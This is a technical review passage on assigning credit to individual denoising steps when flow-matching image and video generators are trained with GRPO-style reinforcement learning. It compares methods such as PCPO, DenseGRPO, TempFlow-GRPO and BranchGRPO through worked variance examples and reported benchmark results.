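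When every denoising step gets equal credit, an update can reinforce a mistake in a single trajectory, but the average update still discourages any mistake that lowers the expected reward. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an early step gives an object the wrong colour, a later step repairs it, and the finished picture scores well, so the update reinforces the mistake along with the repair. This does not bias the average update, because the same mistake also turns up in trajectories where nothing repairs it, and those score lower. If later steps always repair the mistake without lowering the reward, it is harmless and deserves no penalty.

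### How much noise it adds

Suppose a generator has only two steps, which draw the numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ independently from Gaussians with standard deviations 1 and 0.1. The parameters are the two means, both initially zero, and the reward is $a_1 + a_2$. Raising either mean by some amount raises the expected reward by that amount, so the true gradient is 1 for both.

For a Gaussian with mean zero, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is the draw divided by the variance. With uniform credit, the two estimates from one sample are therefore

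$$\hat g_1 = (a_1+a_2)\,\frac{a_1}{1^2}, \qquad \hat g_2 = (a_1+a_2)\,\frac{a_2}{0.1^2}.$$

Both estimates have the correct mean of 1, but the variance of $\hat g_1$ is 2.01 and that of $\hat g_2$ is 102. The second step's own randomness accounts for 2 of this 102. The other 100 comes from the product $a_1a_2/0.01$, which multiplies the second step's random draw by the first's. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 200 samples for the first step and 10,200 for the second.

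Crediting the second step with $a_2$ alone keeps the average at 1 but lowers the variance to 2, so 200 samples are enough. This credit equals the change $V_2 - V_1$. Subtracting the mean reward of a group, as GRPO does, would hardly help because the expected reward here is already zero, so the baseline has to depend on the first step's action.

For a real generator, nobody knows $V_n$. Sohal and colleagues train a network to estimate it for partly denoised robot movements, then add the resulting per-step advantage to the ordinary one. They compare this with DPPO, which gives every denoising step the same advantage apart from a fixed weight for the step's position. In a simulated task where two arms hand over an object, the average return rose from 356 with DPPO to 439, although the success rate barely changed (90% to 91%). In a lamp assembly task, success rose from 35% to 47%. On three easier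 tasks the difference was small. If the learned values were exact, both advantages would have the same expected gradient up to scale, so less noise is a plausible reason for the improvement.

### What early and late steps do

The example assumes that one step matters much more to the reward than the other. Something similar is true of images. Savani and colleagues derive the order in which a picture emerges from the mixing formula. In natural images, coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale. For a pattern of spatial frequency $k$ (higher means finer), the signal-to-noise ratio at time $t$ is

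$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(k) = \left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^{2} \frac{1}{|k|^{\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that describes how quickly the strength of natural images falls with fineness. Take $\alpha = 2$. A pattern ten times finer than the broad layout then reaches, only at $t \approx 0.09$, the clarity that the layout had at $t = 0.5$. Early steps can therefore settle composition but not texture, and by the time texture emerges most of the composition is fixed.

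Savani and colleagues also scored the predicted clean image at every step with PickScore. They show two trajectories for one prompt whose scores cross repeatedly. One dips at $t = 0.86$ and recovers, the other drops sharply at $t = 0.71$ and recovers, and both finish near 0.90. Uniform credit treats the two almost identically from start to finish. Over 256 prompts, the average size of the change in score was largest in the early steps and shrank toward the end. (Their method uses these changes, the reward gains, as credit.)

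Some of the early change in score must be measurement error, because early predictions of the clean image are blurry and reward models were trained on finished pictures. A large change in score also doesn't prove that training can improve that step. But the pattern agrees with Xue and colleagues' finding that the first 30% of steps contributed more than their share. If early steps do account for most of the differences in reward, late steps are like $a_2$, and their gradient estimates include noise from the randomness of all the steps before them.

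### The steps' gradients differ in size

In their survey of GRPO for generation models, Liu and colleagues describe early and late steps as receiving identical gradient weights. They receive identical advantages, which is a different thing. For a step of length $h$ under the SDE that Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO share, the gradient of the log-probability is

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta = -\,w(t)\; z \cdot \nabla_\theta v_\theta, \qquad w(t) = \frac{\sqrt{h}}{\sigma_t}\left(1+\frac{(1-t)\,\sigma_t^2}{2t}\right),$$

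where $z$ is the noise drawn at that step. The factor $w(t)$ depends only on the sampler's settings. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule the bracket is constant, and $w(t)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{h(1-t)/t}$. For ten equal steps it comes to 0.19 at $t = 0.9$, 0.56 at $t = 0.5$ and 1.69 at $t = 0.1$. The same change in predicted velocity therefore counts nine times as much near the end as near the beginning.

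*GRPO-Guard* (2025) confirmed this by measuring the gradients of Flow-GRPO, which grow as the noise level falls. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports that low-noise steps tend to dominate the update in robot controllers based on flow matching. The imbalance is worse in video models, according to the *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), because their samplers often take very short steps at high noise, and the small $h$ further shrinks gradients that are already close to vanishing there.

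The factor $w(t)$ also makes clipping uneven. A given change in velocity shifts the logarithm of the importance ratio in proportion to $w(t)$, so late steps in Flow-GRPO reach the clipping limit first. *λ-Controlled GRPO* (2026) attributes the spread of the ratios, their inconsistency between steps and the uneven clipping to a single number per step.

The expected gradient is still correct, since $w(t)$ is part of the exact policy gradient. The problem is that Flow-GRPO's large weights fall on the late steps, where the reward of the finished picture is probably least informative about what the step did.

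### Reweighting changes the update

One remedy is to multiply each step's gradient by a weight that evens out the sizes. In practice, one network serves all the denoising steps, so its update is the sum of their gradients, and unequal weights generally change the direction of that sum. If each step had its own network, positive weights would only give each network its own learning rate.

Unequal step weights can even reverse the expected gradient. Suppose the two-step generator has a single parameter, and raising it by 1 raises the mean of $a_1$ by 1 and lowers the mean of $a_2$ by 0.5. The true gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the parameter should go up. If the second step gets three times the weight, the expected gradient becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Training then lowers the reward, and does so more reliably with more samples.

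Weighting the steps also can't replace better credit assignment. If the steps again have separate parameters, a weight of 0.1 on the second step cuts the variance of its gradient estimate from 102 to 1.02, but it also cuts the expected gradient from 1 to 0.1, so the step is as hard to learn as before. It only disturbs the other steps less, which can still help when parameters are shared.

The exact gradient doesn't necessarily give the best step weights either. It is derived for the SDE sampler at one noise schedule, while the finished model usually generates with the ODE, and a different $\sigma_t$ would have given different weights. Whether other weights work better has to be tested, and the answer may depend on the reward. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) tested several schedules of step weights in a related kind of training, which reweights the ordinary denoising loss and needs no step probabilities.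 The best schedule differed between rewards, but each schedule had only one training run, and results varied substantially between random seeds.

### Credit in proportion to step length

Lee and Ye (2025), in *PCPO* (proportionate credit policy optimisation), argue that a step's weight should be proportional to the length of time it covers. One can motivate the rule with ODE sampling, where changing the velocity by some amount during a step of length $h$ moves the picture by $h$ times that amount.

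Existing samplers break the rule in different ways. With DDIM, a common sampler for classic diffusion models, Lee and Ye find weights that vary by orders of magnitude from step to step. DanceGRPO keeps $\sigma_t$ constant, so its weights on FLUX are roughly proportional to $\sqrt{h}$, the square root of the step length. A step four times as long gets only about twice the weight. Because FLUX takes short steps at high noise and long ones at low noise, the early steps get too much weight for their length.

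For classic diffusion models, PCPO changes the sampler. The weight there is $w(t) = C(t)/\sigma_t$, where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the fresh noise and $C(t)$ measures how strongly the predicted noise affects the next state. Lee and Ye solve for the $\sigma_t$ that gives every step the same weight, and then rescale all weights together to match the original average. The required noise levels stay close to the old ones. A flow model would need drastic changes to its sampler, so there PCPO leaves the sampler alone and replaces the weights in the training objective by

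$$w(t_i) = \zeta\, h_i, \qquad \zeta = \sum_j w_{\text{old}}(t_j).$$

The step lengths $h_i$ add up to 1, so the total weight stays the same.

PCPO also replaces the importance ratio in the objective with its logarithm. The ratio should be exactly 1 in the first update from a fresh batch, but Lee and Ye measured averages of 0.99997 to 0.99998 because of rounding errors. With a clip range of 0.0001, that error alone takes up a fifth or more of the range.

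REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the same advantage. That gradient includes $w(t)$, so removing $w(t)$ departs from REINFORCE. Lee and Ye nonetheless defend the rule by analogy with REINFORCE, because they regard $w(t)$ as an arbitrary factor that spoils the equal credit. Of the two corrections, only reweighting the objective of a flow model introduces the bias described above. Changing the noise of a diffusion sampler gives a new policy whose own weights are equal, so the gradient stays exact apart from a common scale.

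Training did get faster. The table lists how many epochs (rounds of generating and updating) each method needed to reach the same reward.

| Baseline | Reward | Target | Baseline's epochs | PCPO's epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION aesthetics | 6.90 | 147 | 118 |
| DDPO, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | match of description to prompt | 0.52 | 191 | 146 |
| DanceGRPO, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPS-v2.1 | 0.370 | 236 | 188 |
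| DanceGRPO, FLUX | HPS-v2.1 | 0.360 | 209 | 148 |

That is 20% to 29% fewer epochs, and each epoch takes no longer than before. The saving depends a lot on the setting. With half the batch size, PCPO reached the aesthetic target in 131 epochs, while DDPO took 260. For the description reward at that batch size, PCPO needed 112 epochs to reach 0.49, while DDPO took 90, and PCPO became faster only later. In small-scale runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO's sampler, PCPO reached higher rewards while staying closer to the original model.

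Picture quality also seems to have suffered less with PCPO. Lee and Ye used the Fréchet inception distance to measure how far each trained model's pictures had drifted from the original model's, and on FLUX the distance was 40.4 with PCPO and 46.2 with DanceGRPO. Human raters preferred FLUX after 120 epochs of PCPO to FLUX after 180 or 240 epochs of DanceGRPO. Scores not used in training mostly favoured PCPO too, but on captions from the MSCOCO dataset, FLUX's CLIP score fell from 0.382 to 0.369 with PCPO and to 0.373 with DanceGRPO. The significance tests for picture quality cover differences between prompts, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

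When Lee and Ye added PCPO's parts to DDPO one at a time, each part reduced clipping, and the proportional weights sped up training the most. They also tried the opposite correction on FLUX, giving all of DanceGRPO's steps equal weight regardless of length, which favours the short, noisy steps even more. Training was slightly faster at first but ended up worse than with the original weights. This is some evidence against favouring noisier steps, as TempFlow-GRPO does, and against removing the effect of step length, as GRPO-Guard and LongCat-Video do. The evidence is direct for GRPO-Guard, whose correction is also meant for DanceGRPO, but only indirect for TempFlow-GRPO, which builds on Flow-GRPO's sampler, and for LongCat-Video, which is a different model. One run on FLUX is also not enough to show which weighting is best in general. In Flow-GRPO, where late steps dominate, a correction toward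 equal weights and one that favours noisy steps both shift weight to earlier steps.

PCPO's weights depend only on a step's place in the schedule. If the step at $t = 0.7$ makes one picture worse and another better, it still gets the same weight in both trajectories. Sohal and colleagues criticise DPPO's fixed weights for the same reason. To replace $a_1 + a_2$ with $a_2$, a method needs an estimate of how good the half-finished state already was.

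## Can credit be assigned by scoring half-finished images?

A simple way to judge a half-finished state is to score the picture it seems to be turning into. The network's output already gives a predicted clean image at every step, and an ordinary reward model can score it. Write $R_n$ for the score of the state at time $t_n$, so that $R_N$ is the reward of the finished picture. Denoising step $n$ changes the score from $R_n$ to $R_{n+1}$, and the reward gain

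$$g_n = R_{n+1} - R_n$$

becomes the credit for that step.

### What the gains assume

Suppose a four-step trajectory starts from pure noise that scores 0.60, and the states after each step score 0.70, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90. Uniform credit gives all four steps the final score of 0.90. The alternatives are to credit each step with the change in score it produces, or with that change plus all later ones.

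| Step | Score before | Score after | Reward gain | Sum of remaining gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two kinds of credit have opposite signs for step 2. The step's own gain is negative, but the trajectory's final score is 0.20 higher than the score when the step began.

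The sum of remaining gains is the safer choice, because all the intermediate scores after $R_n$ cancel:

$$\sum_{m=n}^{N-1} g_m = r(x_0,c) - R_n .$$

This is the final reward minus a baseline. The baseline depends only on the state before the step, so it leaves the expected gradient unchanged even if the reward model's scores for half-finished states are worthless. A bad score just fails to reduce the variance. But the sum still contains the randomness of every later step, so step 2 gets 0.20 partly because step 3 went well.

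The single gain leaves out that later randomness, but it replaces the final reward with $R_{n+1}$. The right credit is the change in expected reward, $V_{n+1} - V_n$. The single gain therefore gives the right expected gradient only if $R_{n+1}$ equals $V_{n+1}$, or differs from it by an amount that the step's own draw doesn't affect.

A step may have effects that don't appear in the next prediction. For example, an early step might move two blobs apart so that later steps can draw them as separate wolves. The benefit then appears in the later steps' gains, and the early step gets no credit for it.

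The score can also be wrong because the predicted clean image is an average over possible pictures, and the reward of an average picture is not the average reward. Suppose the prompt asks for one wolf, and a state is equally likely to lead to a wolf on the left or on the right. Every finished picture gets a reward of 1, so the expected reward is 1. But the predicted clean image shows two faint wolves, and a detector that counts both gives it 0. The step that settles the wolf's position then gets a credit of 1 for raising the score, although it only made the prediction clearer.

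Savani and colleagues defend crediting each step with only its own gain by pointing out that the gains add up to the total improvement from the starting noise to the finished picture. That fact supports crediting each step with the sum of the remaining gains instead. They also cite a theorem on greedy optimisation, which requires that the reward never falls and that gains diminish. They don't verify these conditions, and the scores in their example trajectories fall and recover.

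### Stepwise-Flow-GRPO

Their method, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, uses single gains. One training iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and one starting noise, which all trajectories in the group share.
2. Generate the trajectories by SDE sampling and store every state.
3. From each stored state, run five ODE steps to a finished picture and score it.
4. Compute the reward gain of every denoising step.
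5. Subtract the mean gain and divide by the standard deviation, both taken over all steps and trajectories in the group.
6. Update the network with the GRPO objective, using these per-step advantages in place of $A_i$.

With a single ODE step, the third item would give the predicted clean image with almost no extra computation. Five steps give a sharper picture but require 50 extra network applications per ten-step trajectory, which can run in parallel.

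Normalising over all steps together preserves the larger gains of early steps. When Savani and colleagues normalised each step separately, training converged more slowly but reached a similar final reward. However, with one mean for all steps, a step whose gains are usually above average gets a positive advantage in most trajectories. This fixed offset adds variance but no bias. They also tried subtracting a running average for each step, which removes the offset, but it made no significant difference.

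They also tried crediting each step with its later gains, multiplying each gain by 0.95 per step of delay. (In the example, step 2 would get 0.18.) This did no better than using the single gain. Either the delayed effects were small in this setting (PickScore on GenEval prompts), or the extra randomness cancelled the benefit of including them.

The method comes with a modified sampler, because Flow-GRPO's sampler leaves visible noise in the pictures and reward models are used to clean ones. To go from time $t$ to $s$, the new sampler mixes the predicted clean image and the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$ as the ODE would, but replaces part of the predicted noise with fresh noise $z$:

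$$x_s = (1-s)\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{s^2-\sigma^2}\;\hat{\epsilon} + \sigma z, \qquad \sigma = 0.9\, s\sqrt{1-t}.$$

The squares of the two noise weights add up to $s^2$, so the total noise matches the schedule. For the pixel used earlier, a step from $t = 0.5$ to 0.4 now has a mean of 0.36 and adds fresh noise of 0.25. With a perfect network, the total noise level is 0.4, compared with 0.415 under Flow-GRPO's sampler.

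Savani and colleagues describe this noise as strongest at $t = 1$, but their formula gives zero there. With ten equal steps, the noise peaks at about 0.30 near $t = 0.7$. Taken literally, the formula means the first step can't be trained, because a step without fresh noise provides no policy gradient.

In tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, the method earned more reward per training step than Flow-GRPO in all four settings and reached a higher final reward in three. The modified sampler sped up both methods, and stepwise credit still outperformed Flow-GRPO when both used it.

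The extra completions slow generation, which took 24.4 seconds per iteration instead of 13.7 with PickScore, and 29.8 instead of 7.9 with ImageReward. Savani and colleagues nonetheless report that training converged in 20% to 40% less total time. Flow-GRPO also diverged after about 500 steps on a mixture of text accuracy and PickScore, while the stepwise version kept improving.

The improvement in the pictures is less clear. After training on PickScore, both methods score 0.60 on GenEval without classifier-free guidance. With guidance, the stepwise version scores 0.71 and Flow-GRPO 0.68, and most of the difference comes from counting and position. In a longer run trained on the GenEval reward itself, the stepwise version reached 0.87 after 400 GPU hours, compared with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. But Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 in its developers' experiments, so this is at most evidence that the stepwise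 version learns faster.

### Can reward models judge blurry predictions?

Most reward models are trained on finished images. *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) argues that a noisy intermediate state generally contains too little clean visual information for such a model, and that only the finished image can be scored reliably.

The best test of this comes from *DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which also credits steps with reward gains and varies how many ODE steps produce the image to be scored. With one step, the reward model scored the blurry prediction itself, and training did worse than plain Flow-GRPO, which gives every step the same credit. Two steps did better, and running all the remaining steps did best. Twenty training steps took 11 GPU hours with one ODE step, 13 with two and 19 with all the remaining steps, but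 the full completion was still ahead at equal training time.

The evidence from Stepwise-Flow-GRPO is less consistent. The main paper reports that completions of one to three steps give noisy scores and harm training, but its supplement reports little difference between two, five and eight steps. Both results are compatible with DenseGRPO's finding that a single step is too few.

A full completion is an ordinary picture, so the reward model can judge it. Whether it represents the half-finished state is another matter. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, treat the ODE completion as an average over everything the SDE might have produced from that state, because the two samplers have the same distribution at every time. But that equality holds over all trajectories together, not over those that pass through one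 state. Suppose the prompt asks for four wolves, and 60% of the SDE completions from some state show four and the rest three. The expected reward is 0.9, while the single ODE completion earns either 1 or 0.75. (Branching averages several random continuations instead.)

A better argument for ODE completions is that the gain then measures how one random step changes the image the ODE would produce. If noise entered only at that step, the gain would be an unbiased estimate of the step's credit. The trained model also normally uses the ODE anyway.

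Reward gains also provide a check on the scores. If $R_n$ were the expected reward under SDE sampling, the gains at each step would average zero. But in DenseGRPO's plots for Flow-GRPO's usual noise level, every trajectory lost reward at the second-to-last step. The ODE completions evidently overestimated the reward that SDE sampling would reach from these states, probably because few denoising steps remained to repair the damage from fresh noise.

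Even when all gains are negative, subtracting the group mean gives the least damaged pictures a positive advantage, so Deng and colleagues are not quite right that training then lacks positive guidance. But noise that nearly always does harm is a poor way to explore, so DenseGRPO adjusts the noise separately for each step. It samples many trajectories, raises the noise slightly at steps where positive and negative gains are about equally common, and lowers it elsewhere. The adjustment improved training on PickScore, although DenseGRPO beat Flow-GRPO even without it.

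### Crediting delayed effects

TP-GRPO, a method from Tong and colleagues, credits most steps with their own gain alone but credits some steps, called turning points, with their later effects too. The overall trend of a trajectory is the sign of its final reward minus the score of the picture that the ODE would have made from the same starting noise. A step is a turning point if the previous step's gain goes against this trend, its own gain matches the trend, and the change from the score before the step to the final reward also matches it. A turning point gets the sum of the remaining gains. The first step has no predecessor, so it gets this sum if its own gain matches the trend.

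In the earlier example, step 3's credit rises from 0.25 to 0.35 because the trend is upward and the step reverses a loss. Step 1's credit rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Steps 2 and 4 keep their credits of −0.15 and 0.10.

This rule loses the guarantee that makes the sum attractive, because it uses later results to decide which steps get the sum. If the scores were exact, any gains after a step would be due to luck rather than to that step. A stricter version of the rule includes these later gains only when they agree with the step's own gain. A turning point that gains 0.01 is then credited with 0.31 if a lucky rise of 0.30 follows, but still with 0.01 if a fall of 0.30 follows. This exaggerates small gains, but it may still help if the intermediate scores miss real delayed effects.

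Both TP-GRPO and DenseGRPO used Flow-GRPO's setup. The results for TP-GRPO are from its less strict version, and PickScore is again multiplied by 100.

| Training reward | Flow-GRPO, as given for DenseGRPO | DenseGRPO | Flow-GRPO, rerun for TP-GRPO | TP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.967 | 0.971 |
| Text accuracy | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.958 | 0.972 |
| PickScore | 23.31 | 24.64 | 24.02 | 24.73 |

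DenseGRPO's lead of 1.33 on PickScore is relative to the figure from the original Flow-GRPO experiments. When Tong and colleagues reran Flow-GRPO, it scored 0.71 higher, which is more than half of that lead. Their own lead of 0.71 is therefore the more careful estimate of what step-level credit can add. The other two rewards have little room left for improvement.

TP-GRPO's advantage is clearer in the learning curves. Without a KL penalty, it took about 700 training steps to reach the PickScore that Flow-GRPO reached in about 2,300, and it stayed ahead when the two were compared at equal training time. These comparisons test the whole method, so they don't show how much the turning points add beyond using reward gains alone.

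Results on held-out metrics are mixed. After training on PickScore, DenseGRPO had a higher aesthetic score than Flow-GRPO (6.35 against 5.92) but a lower score on DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality (4.06 against 4.22). After training on GenEval, its DeQA score was 3.83, compared with 4.01 for Flow-GRPO and 4.07 for the original model. Deng and colleagues acknowledge slight reward hacking in some tasks. TP-GRPO mostly matched or slightly exceeded Flow-GRPO on held-out metrics, though its less strict version lost some image quality in text rendering.

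*Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (2025) also rejects purely immediate rewards as short-sighted. Its method, VGPO, treats the flow model as a one-step generator to get an instant reward at each step. It then estimates the discounted sum of the rewards after an action and uses this value to reweight the steps in the update. An undiscounted sum of instant rewards leads back to the final reward only if each reward is a gain in score. If each reward is the score itself, a trajectory also earns credit for looking good early, even when the finished picture is no better. DenseGRPO did worse than uniform credit when it, too, used one-step generation.

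### Training a reward model on noisy states

The reward model can also be trained on noisy states, so that they don't need to be cleaned up first. Zhong, Lian and colleagues (2026) did this for HunyuanVideo in *Euphonium*. They collected 200,000 generated videos that people had labeled good or bad, paired good videos with bad ones, and added the same noise to both encoded videos in each pair. They then trained a small network, built from eight of the generator's layers, to rank the good video higher. At every noise level tested, the network agreed with a reward model for finished videos on more than 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

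In principle, this is closer to an expected reward than the score of a blurry average is, since the network learns which noisy states tend to belong to good videos. But it is trained on finished videos with noise added, and the states the generator passes through during reinforcement learning may differ. The network also works only with one generator's encoding, so a new generator needs a new reward model.

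At each denoising step, Euphonium adds an advantage based on the group-normalised score of the noisy state to one based on the group-normalised reward of the finished video. The paper's formula and pseudocode use the score of the state before the step, rather than the change in score over the step. The step can't have influenced that score, so in an ordinary policy gradient the term would average to zero. It may still have an effect in Euphonium, because the method also uses the reward model's gradient to steer sampling during the second half of denoising, and trains the generator to reproduce the steered steps. The score can then change how strongly the generator imitates those steps.

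On VBench2, a benchmark for video generators, Euphonium scored 54.24, DanceGRPO 51.85 and the original model 51.09. Euphonium scored 53.95 without the noisy-state advantage, so step-level credit accounts for little of its lead. Its score fell to 53.61 without steering and to 53.59 without the final reward. Steering throughout denoising also lowered the score, to 53.64. Zhong and colleagues suggest that early steering disturbs structure and motion as they form, even though the reward model is reasonably accurate at that stage.

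### Step weights without intermediate scores

SuperFlow weights each step without scoring half-finished images. It multiplies the final advantage by $k\,\eta_n^{\gamma}$, where $\eta_n$ is the spread of the noise drawn at step $n$, and $k$ and $\gamma$ are constants. If $\gamma = 1$, this makes Flow-GRPO's uneven gradient weights proportional to step length, as Lee and Ye proposed in PCPO. Like PCPO's weights, SuperFlow's are the same for every trajectory.

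The step weights helped most with rendering text. With the same training budget, Chen and colleagues measured a text accuracy of 0.725 for Flow-GRPO and 0.826 with the weights added. SuperFlow's other component, which varies the number of samples per prompt, scored 0.703 on its own, and the two together scored 0.841. The differences on GenEval were much smaller, with 0.783 for Flow-GRPO, 0.798 for the step weights alone and 0.805 for the full method. These scores are well below what Flow-GRPO reaches with longer training, so they mainly show how fast the methods learn at first.

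## Can credit be isolated by controlling where randomness enters?

A reward gain estimates the effect of one denoising step in a trajectory where all the other steps were random too. Removing the other randomness isolates that effect more directly. Suppose several samples are identical up to one step, only that step adds fresh noise, and deterministic ODE sampling finishes them all. Any difference in their final rewards then comes from the noise at that step, and the reward model only has to score finished images.

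In the earlier example of a two-step generator, fixing the first draw at its mean of zero reduces the reward to $a_2$, so estimating the second step's gradient takes 200 samples instead of 10,200. These samples contain no information about the first step, so estimating its gradient takes another 200.

In principle, a sampler can safely switch between the ODE and the SDE within a trajectory, because both give the same distribution of states at every time if the network is accurate.

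### A window of random steps

Li, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MixGRPO*, confine the noise to a few consecutive steps, which they call a window. Their main experiments use FLUX with 25 denoising steps and a window of four. Training goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and one starting noise, which all samples in the group share.
2. Generate the samples with SDE steps inside the window and ODE steps outside it.
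3. Score the finished pictures and compute one advantage for each.
4. Update the network on the four steps in the window, all with the same advantage.
5. After every 25 training iterations, move the window one step toward the finished picture.

With several reward models, numbered by $k$, the advantage of picture $i$ is

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_k(x_0^i,c) - \operatorname{mean}_j\, r_k(x_0^j,c)}{\operatorname{std}_j\, r_k(x_0^j,c)} .$$

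With a single reward model, MixGRPO uses the ordinary GRPO advantage, so every step in the window still gets the same credit. It removes the noise from the other 21 steps, but it doesn't separate the effects of the four random steps inside the window.

Granular-GRPO, the method in *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025), makes only one step random at a time. It also finishes each sample several times, using ODE steps of different lengths, and scores all the results, so the credit depends less on any one step length.

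Adding noise at a single step is a problem near the end of denoising, where it hardly changes the picture. In *TempFlow-GRPO*, He, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured this with groups of 24 samples for each of 200 prompts, adding noise at one of ten steps. The standard deviation of PickScore within a group was highest when the noise entered at one of the first three steps and fell almost to zero near the end. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so a late step gets advantages as large as an early one, even when the differences in score are mostly reward-model error.

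*E-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) merges consecutive low-entropy steps into one long SDE step and uses the ODE for the rest. Entropy measures how unpredictable a step is. For a Gaussian step it depends only on the spread, which is larger for longer steps, so merging raises the entropy. *E-GRPO* then normalises rewards only among samples that share the same merged step.

### Branching at every step

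TempFlow-GRPO isolates every step in turn by branching. The default setup starts with four starting noises per prompt and makes six branches from each, which matches Flow-GRPO's group size of 24:

1. Run the ODE from each starting noise and store the state at every step.
2. From each stored state, take six SDE steps with different noise.
3. Finish all six branches with the ODE and score the pictures.
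4. Normalise the rewards among branches with the same starting noise.
5. Update the network on the random steps only.

If branch $i$ leaves the stored trajectory at step $n$ and its finished picture earns $R_n^i$, its advantage is

$$A_n^i = \frac{R_n^i - \operatorname{mean}_j R_n^j}{\operatorname{std}_j R_n^j}.$$

A theorem in the paper correctly attributes all the variation in reward to the branching step. It also attributes all of the model's influence on that variation to this step, which is too strong, because the same network runs the ODE steps before and after the branch, and changing its parameters changes those steps too. The update omits those steps, which are trained when the branch is placed at them instead.

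The method also multiplies each step's objective by its noise level $\eta_n = \sigma_{t_n}\sqrt{h_n}$, rescaled to average 1 over all steps. To see why, let $g_n$ be the gradient of the final reward with respect to the state just after step $n$. A small amount of noise changes the reward roughly in proportion, so a branch that draws the noise $z$ earns the mean reward plus $\eta_n\, z\cdot g_n$. The standard deviation of the rewards is $\eta_n\|g_n\|$, and dividing by it gives

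$$A_n \approx \frac{z\cdot g_n}{\|g_n\|}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\,z\,A_n\,] \approx \frac{g_n}{\|g_n\|}.$$

The second expression has norm 1 at every step, regardless of how much the step affected the reward. The remaining factor, $w(t)$, grows ninefold in Flow-GRPO as $t$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The noise level $\eta_n$ falls by the same factor, so multiplying $w(t)$ by $\eta_n$ makes each step's weight proportional to the step's length, as in PCPO.

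This weighting removes the priority that late steps had, though He and colleagues describe it as giving priority to the noisy early steps. Reweighting the steps of an exact policy gradient introduces bias, but here it partly corrects a distortion caused by normalising each step separately. The exact gradient for a step is proportional to $h_n g_n$. Normalisation removes both $\eta_n$ and $\|g_n\|$, and the weight restores only $\eta_n$, so steps that hardly affect the reward for reasons other than low noise still count too much.

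In tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, TempFlow-GRPO scored 0.97 on GenEval after 3,800 training steps, while Flow-GRPO scored 0.88 after the same number. TempFlow-GRPO reached 0.95 in about 2,000 steps, and Flow-GRPO took about 5,600. On PickScore, TempFlow-GRPO finished about 1.7% ahead of the original Flow-GRPO and 1.0% ahead of a version with more stable normalisation.

However, comparing the methods by training steps understates the computation that branching requires. A ten-step trajectory takes ten network evaluations, but finishing a branch from every step takes 9 + 8 + … + 0 = 45. Sampling therefore takes about 4.5 times as much computation as in Flow-GRPO, while the update takes the same amount. He and colleagues report that the method is still faster overall, and that at higher resolutions it matches Flow-GRPO's final performance in a third to a half of the time.

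Most of the improvement on GenEval may come from the noise weighting, which adds almost no computation, rather than from branching. After 1,200 steps, the weighting raised the score from 0.82 to 0.92, while branching added about 0.05 and grouping by starting noise about 0.02. On PickScore, branching and weighting both helped, and grouping by starting noise helped further.

### Trees that share steps

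Branching can also reduce the compute needed for sampling, if the samples share their early steps and each branch splits only a few times. Eight independent samples of ten steps take 80 network evaluations. If they share the first four steps and then separate, they take 4 + 8 × 6 = 52, which is 35% fewer. But all eight are then identical in those four steps, which largely determine the composition, so comparing them can't show which early decisions were good.

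A tree is a compromise in which the samples separate gradually. *BranchGRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from one noise sample and splits every branch in two at steps 0, 3, 6 and 9 of 20, which gives 16 finished pictures. This lowers the average number of model evaluations per picture from 20 to 13.7. Moving the splits to steps 0, 5, 10 and 15 shares more of the work and cuts the time per iteration from 493 to 340 seconds, but lowers the HPS-v2.1 score from 0.363 to 0.354. Splitting only in the second half of denoising also gave lower rewards.

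Li and colleagues tested whether sharing steps reduces diversity by comparing 4,096 pictures from BranchGRPO with as many from DanceGRPO, and found nearly the same overall distribution. This doesn't settle the question, because sharing steps leaves the distribution of each single picture unchanged by construction and only changes how similar the pictures in one group are.

A tree assigns credit by passing the final rewards back toward the root. Each half-finished state gets an average of the rewards of the pictures that descend from it. BranchGRPO also uses SDE sampling between the splits, so this average estimates the expected reward over random completions, whereas the reward from a single ODE completion does not. The method then normalises these averages across all states at the same depth and uses each normalised value as the advantage of the step that led to that state.

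For example, suppose a first split leads to states A and B. The pictures from A earn 0.8 and 0.6, and those from B earn 0.4 and 0.2. A is worth 0.7 and B 0.3, so the steps that led to them get advantages of 1 and −1. At the second split, the four steps get 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The step that led to 0.6 is thus reinforced even though it did worse than the alternative from the same state. Comparing only the two branches from each state would have given it −1. The tree therefore isolates the second split less well than TempFlow-GRPO would, because part of the second step's credit still comes from the first. That adds noise but no bias. (The proof in the BranchGRPO paper that this baseline reduces variance compares branches from the same state, while the method compares all states at one depth.)

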